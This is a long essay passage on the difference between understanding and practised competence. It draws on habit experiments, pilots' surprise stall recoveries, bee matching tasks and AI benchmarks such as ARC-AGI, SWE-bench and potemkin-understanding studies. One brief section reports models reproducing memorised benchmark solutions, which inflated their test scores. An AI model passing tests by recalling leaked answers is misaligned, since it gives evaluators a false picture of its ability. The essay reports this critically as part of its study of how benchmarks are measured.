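In the third experiment, 43 people earned coins by pressing keys in response to abstract logos. They practised two of the logos for three days and two for only one. After an imaginary stock market crash, some coins would reduce a player's score. The logos now appeared in quick succession, for a second each, which should have favoured habit. People did equally well with the logos they had practised for one day and those they had practised for three.

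The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, were attempts to repeat Tricomi's. In New York, the group that trained for three days pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had eaten too much of, by similar amounts. The Amsterdam result was the same, although the three-day group there was more likely to say they had pressed without having to remember to. Their pressing may have felt more automatic without becoming less flexible.

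De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that more training might have produced the effect they didn't find, and they cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit. They also point out that Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have been stressful enough to make it harder to pursue a goal. But a consortium of four laboratories later ran a preregistered experiment and also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

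Even with more participants, the test also can't show whether someone who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack has a strong habit or is bad at acting on her goals. De Wit and colleagues think this matters for research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, where patients do poorly on such tests. The patients may have more trouble overriding habits that are no stronger than anyone else's.

### A habit that shows only in a hurry

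Perhaps the people in these experiments had formed habits but had enough time to overrule them. In 2019 Robert Hardwick, John Krakauer and others tested this idea at Johns Hopkins University. Their 22 participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar Phoenician letters, and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the letters.

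With no time limit, the participants took about 44 trials to learn the new arrangement. The same people took about 40 when they did the experiment with other letters and hardly any practice, so four days of practice seemed to have left no habit.

Next, the experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, while the letter could appear at any time in the 1.2 seconds before it. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, they could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the key that had been right during the four days of practice. With more time, they usually pressed the key that was now correct. People who had barely practised the old arrangement did not show this tendency to press the old key.

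Hardwick and colleagues explained this with a simple model. The old response is ready at a time T_A after the letter appears, and the new one at a later time T_B. Both times vary from trial to trial. If a person has to act at time t, she makes the old response when T_A has passed and T_B hasn't, so if we ignore guesses

P(old response) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t).

Suppose that after 0.45 seconds a practised person has the old response ready on 90% of trials and the new one on 40%. She will then make the old response 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. If the new response is ready on 98% of trials after 0.9 seconds, the figure falls to about 2%. The habit is as strong as before, but she has had time to replace the old response with the new one.

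Another 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials. They made the old response even more often when they had little time. According to the model, most of this increase came from speed, because the old response was ready sooner and so there was more time in which they could make it by mistake. These people also made more of these errors without a time limit, apparently because they had grown used to answering fast.

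The people in this experiment knew which key was right. They had shown this by getting every letter right five times in a row, and they could choose correctly again if given another half second. It is natural to say that they understood the new arrangement throughout but couldn't always use that understanding in time. If failing in a new case always revealed a lack of understanding, we would have to say that they lacked it at 0.45 seconds and had it at 0.9.

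The same is true of Carr if she opens the valve by mistake on the night of the fire, but not of Ames, who would open it no matter how long he had to think.

### Routine and adaptive experts

These experiments last a few weeks at most, while the operators have been at work for years. Hatano and Inagaki, who described the gardener with the automatic greenhouse, were interested in that longer period. They distinguished two kinds of expert in a 1984 article, and a 1986 version made the distinction well known. Routine experts are fast, accurate and automatic, but they can't adapt when the materials or the problem change. Adaptive experts are just as efficient but also understand why their skill works, so they can alter it or invent a new procedure.

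The distinction grew partly out of research on the abacus, a frame of beads for doing arithmetic. Hatano and a colleague found that Japanese third-graders who learned to use one in after-school classes became faster and more accurate at adding and subtracting on paper, and made fewer systematic errors. But they understood the principles of carrying and borrowing no better than before. They did well because written arithmetic shares some basic steps with the abacus, such as recalling which two numbers add up to ten.

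The best abacus users can calculate on an imaginary abacus, often faster than with a real one. Hatano and his colleagues found that these "grand experts" could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters of the alphabet or names of fruit was ordinary, at around seven items. They seem to have stored the digits as a picture of beads, because visual and spatial tasks disrupted their memory for them.

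Practice without understanding can carry over to new tasks. Using the abacus improved the children's written sums, even though they weren't practising those. Success beyond the practised cases therefore doesn't prove understanding. But the benefit extended only to tasks that used the same parts. To find out whether a child understood borrowing, we could ask her why it is allowed or give her a sum with an unfamiliar layout.

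Hatano and Inagaki suggested that three things influence whether people become adaptive experts. The first is how much their conditions vary. The second is whether a reward or an evaluation depends on the result. People who expect either are reluctant to try variations, since the usual method is the safest. In one of Hatano and Inagaki's experiments, college students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Those who expected the experimenters to evaluate their work spent longer on it and looked up more words, but did less to convey what the letter only implied. The third influence is whether the people around a learner value knowing why a method works or only getting the work done promptly.

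All of this would push workers at a water plant towards routine expertise, because the alarms are alike, a mistake could be serious, and the manager wants the light off. Carr may have learned what the light indicates despite the conditions of her job.

Hatano and Inagaki called the evidence on what separates the two kinds of expert "scanty" and their own proposals speculation. They noted that becoming a grand expert takes thousands of hours, so researchers can't randomly assign people to become one. They recommended comparing cultures instead, but people in different cultures also differ in many other ways.

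Later reviews of expertise have kept the distinction and mostly use it to explain why some experts can transfer what they know while others falter when their surroundings change. That explanation is circular if researchers identify adaptive experts by how well they handle new tasks. To test Hatano and Inagaki's claim, researchers would have to measure understanding separately, for instance by asking people to explain a procedure, and then see whether the results predicted how well they coped with a change. Even then, some people might cope well and explain badly, as Lipton's examples of tacit understanding suggest.

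### Pilots who know the procedure

Airline pilots are a good test case because they practise for emergencies they may never meet. In 2013 Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them three abnormal events that pilots have to practise regularly. Each event came up once as it did in training and once when the pilot had no reason to expect it. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied a great deal from pilot to pilot.

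Casner and colleagues thought that training had become too predictable. A pilot who knows before a session that an engine will fail practises dealing with the failure but not recognising it.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, noted that the 2013 experiment didn't report a check on whether the pilots were surprised, and designed an experiment that included one. It concerned the aerodynamic stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

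The 20 pilots, all men, had flown nearly 7,000 hours on average. Each first heard a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised recovering from eight upsets, including four stalls. He repeated the last one until he got it right. Each pilot later faced another stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Half had the warning first.

To make the unannounced stall a surprise, the experimenters told the pilots that they had moved on to a study of disorientation. Just before the stall began, they asked the pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale displayed low beside the throttle, so that he looked away from his instruments.

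They then checked four parts of the recovery. The numbers show how many of the 20 pilots carried out each part correctly.

| Part of the recovery | Warned | Surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic engine control first | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Keep it down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim control to help | 9 | 3 |

On these measures, 14 of the 20 pilots did worse when surprised, and the other six did equally well with and without a warning. Surprised pilots took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond, compared with 2.0 seconds when warned, though some of that delay may come from having looked away. Every pilot still recovered without losing a dramatic amount of height.

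### Missing understanding, or understanding out of reach?

The pilots may have struggled for several reasons. Some probably hadn't mastered the procedure, since only about half met most of the criteria even when warned. Landman and colleagues say the practice session was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might have protected them from the effects of surprise.

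But this can't explain why the same pilots did worse without a warning. Ten of them began by pushing the nose down when they knew a stall was coming but failed to do so when they didn't know, a few minutes apart. They can hardly have lost whatever understanding of stalls they had in between and, in half the cases, regained it.

Stress doesn't seem to have been the main cause in this experiment. The pilots rated their anxiety at 4.1 out of 10 when surprised and 3.3 when warned, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute both times. Their skin conducted electricity better after the surprise, but that can be a sign of either stress or mental effort. Stress may matter more in real emergencies, which are much more frightening than a simulator.

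Landman and colleagues think the pilots interpreted what they saw within the wrong frame, by which they mean a structure of related knowledge and procedures. A pilot who believes he is taking part in a study of disorientation has to realise that he isn't before he can retrieve the procedure for a stall, and this takes effort. One pilot said he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch".

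This fits the distinction between understanding a subject and understanding a situation. The pilots knew what a stall was and mostly knew what to do about it, but for a few seconds they didn't understand that they were in one. Carr would be in the same position if she blamed the groaning pipes on the cold. She would fail on the night that mattered, despite having nothing more to learn about the plant.

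If pilots lack the ability to recognise the situation, they should be able to practise it. In an interview with PsyPost (2018), Landman said that unpredictable and varied training forces pilots to make sense of what is happening, which helps them build better mental models. In a further experiment, she and her colleagues compared pilots trained this way with pilots trained on predictable scenarios. The varied training helped pilots apply what they had learned to an unexpected situation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the control tests.

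A supervisor who had seen only the control tests would have thought both courses equally good, just as the alarm log made Ames and Carr look equally competent. The result also gives some support to Hatano and Inagaki's guess about the farmer and the gardener, since experimenters controlled who had the varied experience. Landman inferred from how the pilots flew that their mental models had improved, but the result doesn't show this. Varied practice might also have made them quicker to drop a mistaken assumption, regardless of how well they understood stalls.

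### Bees and the rule of sameness

The pilots had the knowledge, but their performance suffered. The honeybees that some researchers suggest passed Descartes's test raise the opposite possibility, since they succeed in new cases but can't explain anything. Martin Giurfa and colleagues at the Free University of Berlin published the honeybee experiment in *Nature* in 2001.

A bee encountered a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and found sugar solution only in the arm that matched it. The bees carried the rule over from colours to smells, and they could also match patterns that differed in orientation, as Kenneth Lee reported in *The Scientist*. Bees could also learn the reverse rule, choosing the arm that differed from the sample.

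The new stimuli are essential because, with only two colours, a bee could succeed by learning two separate rules, "after blue, take blue" and "after yellow, take yellow". Neither rule would help with a smell it had never met in the maze. To choose correctly then, it has to respond to how the sample and the arm are related. Giurfa (2021) writes in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* that an animal must encode such a relation independently of the physical nature of the objects.

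It is less clear how much a bee needs to understand to do this. If its brain responds less strongly to something it has just met, the bee could learn to fly towards whatever produces the weaker response, whether that is a colour, a pattern or a smell. It would be using a feeling of familiarity the way Ames uses the light. The feeling is a reliable sign that two things are the same, but the bee might have no idea of anything beyond the feeling.

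We could test whether a bee relies on familiarity by making familiarity an unreliable sign. If the experimenters showed the bee both options just before it entered the maze, both would be familiar, and a bee that relied on familiarity alone should have trouble choosing. A person who understood the rule could still choose correctly, as long as she remembered which option was the sample. If the bee could too, it would be harder to deny that it had grasped something about sameness, although it couldn't explain what it had grasped.

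Even on the simplest account, the bee's competence is more robust than that of many people who have learned a formula for water-jar problems, because the bee can deal with kinds of stimuli it has never practised on. It would have some understanding if understanding required only coping with new cases, but none if understanding required being able to explain the rule. We can't tell from the experiment which requirement to adopt.

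### How far success in new cases separates from routine success

Practised people can succeed every time in familiar conditions and then do badly when conditions change. Less practised people and animals can do better in the new conditions because they have no routine to interfere. Someone who has never learned the formula for water-jar problems will usually find the short solution that a practised person misses, and a moderately trained rat may adjust to a change in the value of its food better than one with far more experience.

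The separation is rarely complete. Surprised pilots carried out only some parts of the recovery, and people at Johns Hopkins made the old key presses less often when they had more time to prepare. Choosing a single number of criteria or milliseconds as the point where understanding began would be arbitrary.

Someone who agrees with Brandom or Koralus can accept all these results without concluding that understanding is something that routine success lacks and success in new cases reveals. On this view, a pilot who recovers well from a stall only with a warning has a narrower competence than one who also recovers well without it, and we needn't add that he has or lacks a further state called understanding. Likewise, on this view, the people who pressed the old key had a competence that took about a second to exercise.

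Queloz and Beckmann could accept the results too. They would say that the surprised pilot had a good mental model but failed to use it in time, and that the abacus children performed new tasks without a good model of what they were doing. This better explains why the pilot improves as soon as someone tells him a stall is coming, since a single sentence couldn't have taught him the procedure. But someone who thinks competence amounts to understanding can reply that recovering after a hint is one more thing the pilot can do.

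The two sides disagree about whether the pilot who failed for four seconds and then recovered understood his situation all along, came to understand it when he made the switch, or merely began to do the right thing. Another experiment of this kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both sides predict the same flights and key presses.

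## Can tests tell whether an AI system understands?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers then train them further to be useful, and usually compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Much like the operators' log, a high benchmark score rules out guessing, but what else it shows depends on how much the questions differ from what the system was trained on.

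### Has the system seen the question before?

Hardwick and his colleagues knew what their participants had practised because they had supervised every key press. Nobody knows a language model's training data in that detail, because it may include much of the written record, which is too much for even the model's developers to read in full. The data may contain textbooks, old exams with model answers, and discussions of the benchmark itself.

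*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a case in which AI models had very probably trained on a test's published solutions. The test, SWE-bench, consists of 2,294 programming problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The leading models scored close to 80% on a subset that people had checked. An audit then found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking anything up. Scores on a newer benchmark were much lower, but its tasks are also longer and harder, so memorization can't account for the whole difference.

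One remedy is to keep some questions secret. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,700 very difficult academic questions, with a further private set. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably memorised some of them. But a secret question can still closely resemble published ones, so secrecy guarantees only the mildest of the five kinds of novelty, a new instance of a type that may be familiar.

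Memory also doesn't explain every success. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts that models sometimes repeat passages word for word, but points out that training gives them an approximation of how likely each continuation is in a given context, not a table of ready-made replies like the one in Block's machine. Lin suggests checking whether a particular output is a near-copy of something in the training data. This is sensible, though copied words are easier to detect than a copied method.

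### Altering a familiar question

If we can't find out what a system has seen, we can change a question it has probably seen. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer discussed an early example in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, came close to human performance on a test of picking the unstated assumption behind an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" were more common in the correct options. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

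BERT relied on the word "not" as Ames relies on the light. Mitchell and Krakauer took this kind of brittleness as evidence against humanlike understanding but didn't think it settled the matter. They also considered whether language models might have a different kind of understanding from ours.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks that models of the time could do well. One was addition, which they changed from base 10 to base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. They also asked simpler questions to check that the models had taken in the new rule. The models usually did much worse on the altered tasks, though often better than chance. This suggests that the models had some general ability, but that much of their skill was tied to the usual versions of the tasks.

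People who have always used base 10 would make mistakes in base 9 too, especially in a hurry. We would expect them to improve with time to check their work, as the participants at Johns Hopkins improved with an extra half second. Wu and colleagues' results therefore show that practice had shaped the models' performance, but are weaker evidence that the models didn't understand addition.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews a similar dispute about whether models can track what other people believe. In a standard puzzle, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, passed the original puzzle but often still answered that she would think the transparent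 bag contained chocolate.

Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors disappeared when they spelled out what a transparent bag implies. The models may have been able to represent beliefs but not connected transparency with seeing. The hint is fair if we want to know whether the model understands belief, because it removes an obstacle, but it supplies part of the answer if we want to know whether the model understands the situation with the bag.

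Sometimes changing only the wording is enough. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how models did on the same questions in several formulations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median figures for 21 models were:

- 93.8% correct in the original wording;
- 77.8% correct in every wording;
- 97.8% correct in at least one wording.

The usual score overstates what a typical model can do reliably and slightly understates what it can do at all. When the median model failed a question in its original wording, it got the same question right in some other wording 64% of the time. We wouldn't say that a person lacked the arithmetic if she could do a sum when it was reworded, but we might not rely on her to get it right.

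### From skill to learning a new skill

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) for measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets, rather than how skilled it is at a task. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice. He also wanted the tests to be new to the system's developers, since otherwise they could prepare the system for them.

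François Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but AI systems did badly on them for years.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the winning team's press release, the system had no internet access and worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples.

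ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do, and even what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 games and that the best model at launch scored 0.37%. The scoring is severe, however. On each level, a system that finishes gets

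(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second best of ten first-time players. A model that completed every level but needed five times as many actions as that person would score only 4%. The launch scores therefore showed that the models were very inefficient or got stuck, without showing which.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could score 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved from one step to the next. In the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, it scored 62.7%. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with its reasoning preserved.

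ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. This looks a lot like building what Queloz and Beckmann call a mental model. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so the finer comparisons may need some caution. Given these results, a critic can no longer argue that AI systems don't understand because they can't learn anything really new.

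ARC Prize itself doesn't regard a perfect score on its games as proof of general intelligence. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, its reason is that the games are closed and deterministic, while the real world is open-ended. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same position always has the same result, so a signal that a player has correctly interpreted won't fail because a switch has jammed.

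### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Tests designed for people may also mislead us about AI. A teacher can check whether a pupil understands a concept by asking a few good questions, because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this shortcut may not work for AI. They named the problem after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

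In their argument, F is the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, including the mistaken ones. A set of questions S is a good test for people if only the correct interpretation in F gives the right answer to every question in S. But a model might have an interpretation outside F. It could then answer everything in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere in ways no person would, much like Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1004 after 1000.

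Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing new ones or editing a text. In one case, GPT-4o explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

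The main results were "potemkin rates" of 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classifying questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on them so that 1 would mean no better than guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got roughly 28% of these questions wrong, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined.

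The study's comparison with people is weak because it assumes that someone who can define a concept can nearly always use it. Teachers know plenty of students who can recite a definition and then misapply it, and Ames could recite the manual's line about the light. To show that the models' failures were peculiar to AI, the researchers would have needed to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts equally well.

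Some of the errors may also have had little to do with the concepts. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, a language model receives text as numbered chunks, so "unhappiness" might arrive as "un", "h" and "appiness". This makes finding a rhyme a strange task, but it doesn't explain mistakes about game theory. The models were also from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Mancoridis and colleagues' logical point doesn't depend on those rates, and applies to any new system whose possible misunderstandings we don't yet know.

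A person can also fail to understand why her own actions work. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested a language model for this failure on two technical tasks. At each step the model had to state a hypothesis and choose an action, and then it received the results.

In the first job, the model tried to make a program run faster by changing how a compiler translated it into machine instructions. It could see only rough measurements of hardware activity. Its actions helped 72% of the time, but its hypotheses matched the measurements only 41% of the time. With one program, it claimed that its changes helped the computer find data in fast memory more often. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of failed searches in fast memory stayed close to 22.17%.

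In the other job, the model chose settings for training a neural network and could see directly how training was going. Its hypotheses were right 90% of the time, but its actions helped only 60% of the time. It once correctly diagnosed that a change had made training unstable, then chose a remedy that failed, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

With the compiler, the model was like Boyd when she quietened the pipes without thinking of the pressure. Its work on the neural network is weaker evidence that it lacked understanding, because it's possible to understand a problem without being able to fix it, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease but has no cure. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the two jobs also differ in many ways besides how much the model could see, and allows for errors of 10 to 15 percentage points in the figures for explanations. The experiment does show that a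 fluent explanation can accompany either result, so we can't use fluency to tell the results apart.

Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding requires a coherent explanation that fits the facts and that the system acts on. The last condition is the hardest to test from outside. Carr goes to the gauge *because* she thinks the switch has jammed, but a system might produce a correct explanation and take an action it would have chosen without it. We would need evidence from inside the system to tell whether the explanation led to the action.

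### Easy questions, asked again and again

Many benchmarks measure how difficult a problem a model can solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) measures how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. In one example, from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

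The exam has 544 such questions. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of them right. When Kelly and colleagues counted a question as right only if a model answered it correctly on every try and in every slightly different version, the average for those five fell to 86%.

That drop has more than one possible explanation. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly and its mistakes are random, its chance of answering five in a row correctly is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. Such a model might have no particular gap in its understanding and just make occasional mistakes on every type of question. Another model with the same average might always answer most types correctly but be unreliable on a few. Only the second pattern suggests that there is something the model doesn't understand.

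Kelly and colleagues also deliberately built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. This is good for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often models fail at everyday questions.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors about text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also revealed consistent weaknesses in models. The paper points out that such failures show a gap in what models can do but not its cause.

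*Lost in Perception* (2026) examines why models fail physics and geometry problems with diagrams. Researchers corrected what the models had misread by giving them accurate descriptions of the diagrams. The models then solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had failed, but not all. The experiment included only five models and none of the leading closed ones, but it shows how to separate errors in reading a diagram from errors in reasoning.

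A model that reasons well about diagrams but can't read them is a little like the surprised pilots, who understood stalls but for a few seconds didn't understand their own situation. For someone relying on the model to run a plant, though, misreading a diagram could be as dangerous as reasoning badly about it.

### Proving what nobody had proved

The errors about neon signs look odd beside AI systems' recent work in mathematics. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. Known methods for finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers took roughly n² steps, and the first assumption was that no method could lower the exponent. The second was a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points, with an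 exponent of 3.

An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof that these assumptions were false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The exponents are now 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. But the assumptions ruled out any such improvement, and researchers had used them to argue that many other problems were hard.

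The model can't have recalled the answer, because nobody knew it. If anything, its training data would have favored the opposite answer. Trying proofs at random wouldn't have worked either, because there are far too many possible proofs, just as there are too many possible conversations for a machine to store. The model must have been good at choosing which ideas to pursue. It may well have combined methods from its training data, but mathematicians also combine methods they have read about.

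There are similar cases. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Port describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. Mathematicians coordinated the work but didn't contribute expert ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was more of a collaboration. The mathematician Levent Alpöge provided the initial strategy, and Anthropic's AI later found several surprising steps that turned out to be critical.

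On the working description, it is hard to deny that these systems understand some mathematics. A proof shows how one thing depends on others, and here the systems found dependences that no one had seen. Anyone who says they have only mathematical competence would, to be consistent, have to say the same of a mathematician whose only evidence of understanding was a proof, or else explain what more the mathematician has.

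An AI system could be excellent at mathematical proofs and still have a poor understanding of other domains, such as running a control room. Everything that matters to a proof follows from definitions and axioms that the prover already has, and a valid step stays valid. A control room operator, however, has to notice which facts matter, and a sign she relies on may stop being reliable without warning.

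Still, the proofs should affect how we interpret other successes. Before them, someone could assume by default that a language model had memorised the answer whenever it did something impressive. Now that explanation needs evidence in each case, such as the solutions that models could reproduce in the SWE-bench audit. By the same reasoning, a model's failure to read a neon sign doesn't show that it misunderstood the mathematics.

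### Comparing AI systems with people fairly

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024) describes two mistakes people make when they judge language models by human standards. They may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has, because they overlook something irrelevant to that ability that kept the model from doing well. They may also dismiss a model's ability as not genuine because it does the task differently from people.

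They explain the first mistake using the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. "Competence" here means an underlying capacity, not reliable success. When people lose their way in a long sentence, we make allowances for their limited memory, so we should make similar allowances for a machine's limits.

Comparisons between language models and people can easily be unfair. For example, researchers found that models did worse than people on a grammar task using sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the people had been trained on the task before the test and the models hadn't. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

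Tests can also contain errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited answers that had been marked wrong on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of these cases to mistakes in the benchmarks. If the experts are right, those benchmarks substantially understated what the models could do.

The dispute about ARC-AGI-3 is partly about fairness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move would also play badly. Chollet thinks general settings are acceptable if any user can have them, but a setup made specially for the test is not.

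Our earlier restriction on capacities gives much the same result. Letting a model keep its own reasoning only removes an obstacle, whereas a setup that includes a human designer's strategy for the game supplies part of the understanding. With one such setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the setup was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

If we excused every failure as a slip in performance, no test could show that a system lacked understanding, so an excuse should be testable. For example, if a model failed a problem only because it misread the diagram, it should solve the problem when given an accurate description of the diagram. If it still fails, the excuse was wrong, at least for that problem.

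### Five changes, one at a time

None of these tests separates noticing a change from coping with it. Suppose we built a simulated water plant that a language model could run by reading reports and sending commands. For each test, a computer would randomly choose the plant's layout and what its lights mean, and make up names for its instruments. We would then know exactly what the model had practised in this plant, though we still couldn't say what it had read. The model would handle a few hundred ordinary alarms, until it made almost no mistakes, and then we would change one thing without telling it.

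| Kind of novelty | The change | A sign of noticing | Coping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance of a familiar type | The tank is fuller than ever before | Mentions the unusual level | Opens the valve as usual |
| Familiar parts newly combined | Two alarms come on together | Checks how one affects the other | Deals with both |
| Cue that stops being reliable | The alarm light fails while the pressure rises | Compares the light with the gauge | Relies on the gauge |
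| Changed goal | The manager asks for a higher level during a fire | Mentions the conflict with the usual response | Leaves the valve shut |
| New type of problem | A chemical gets into the water | Reports that no alarm covers this | Closes the intake or asks for help |

The test would also need many ordinary nights. A system that reported something odd every night would catch every change, but we would learn nothing from its reports. Suppose one system reports something odd on 95 of 100 changed nights and 90 of 100 ordinary ones, while another does so on 70 of the changed nights and 5 of the ordinary ones. The second misses more changes but is much better at telling the two kinds of night apart.

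We could record whether the system checks an extra instrument or mentions something unusual without being asked. We shouldn't ask it whether anything has changed, because the question would act as a warning, and warnings made a great difference to the pilots. On a separate set of nights, we could give a warning. A system that copes only on those nights probably has the knowledge it needs but doesn't recognise when to use it.

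To measure the accuracy of the system's model separately, we could sometimes ask it to give probabilities for the next readings, then calculate the surprisal of what happens. If the surprisal is high and the system carries on as before, its expectations have failed and it hasn't responded. This wouldn't prove that it didn't register the failure, since it could have done so without mentioning it or acting on it.

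A system can notice a problem without coping with it, or the reverse. Like Boyd on her first bad night, a system might report the groaning pipes and then do nothing useful. Another might open the relief valve every ten minutes whatever the instruments show, and so get through a night with a jammed switch without noticing anything wrong. To catch the second system, we would have to include nights when opening the valve does harm, such as the night of the fire.

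We would repeat every change many times, in different plants and with different wording, and give human operators the same reports, practice and chance to keep notes. Publishing the five results separately would be better than averaging them, because a system that handled everything except a faulty light would average 80% but could still burst the tank at this plant.

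## What does the inside of an AI system show?

Suppose two AI systems run the simulated water plant and get identical scores on all five changes. One works out the pressure from whatever instruments it has. The other has hundreds of separate rules for particular combinations of lights and noises, and these rules happen to cover every night we tested. The two systems might score differently on another night, but we wouldn't know which night to test.

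We can't take the question further with Ames and Carr, because nobody can trace every step in an operator's brain between the light and the valve. With an AI system, researchers can record every number it computes in producing an answer, change one of them, and run the system again on the same input. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses its findings to argue that language models can have internal structures comparable to those behind human understanding. The paper starts from the idea that understanding something means grasping the connections within it, which is close to our working description.

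### Finding a part and changing it

At each stage of processing, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training tends to arrange these points so that, for example, texts about cats lie further along a certain direction than other texts. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

To look for a feature they already have in mind, researchers train a "probe". The simplest kind calculates

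w · x + b,

where x is the model's list of numbers, w is a direction and b is a constant. A positive result means "present" and a negative one "absent". The researchers adjust w and b on labelled examples and then check the probe on new ones. To find features that nobody thought of, they can train a second network to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a very large stock, and then see which texts activate each item most.

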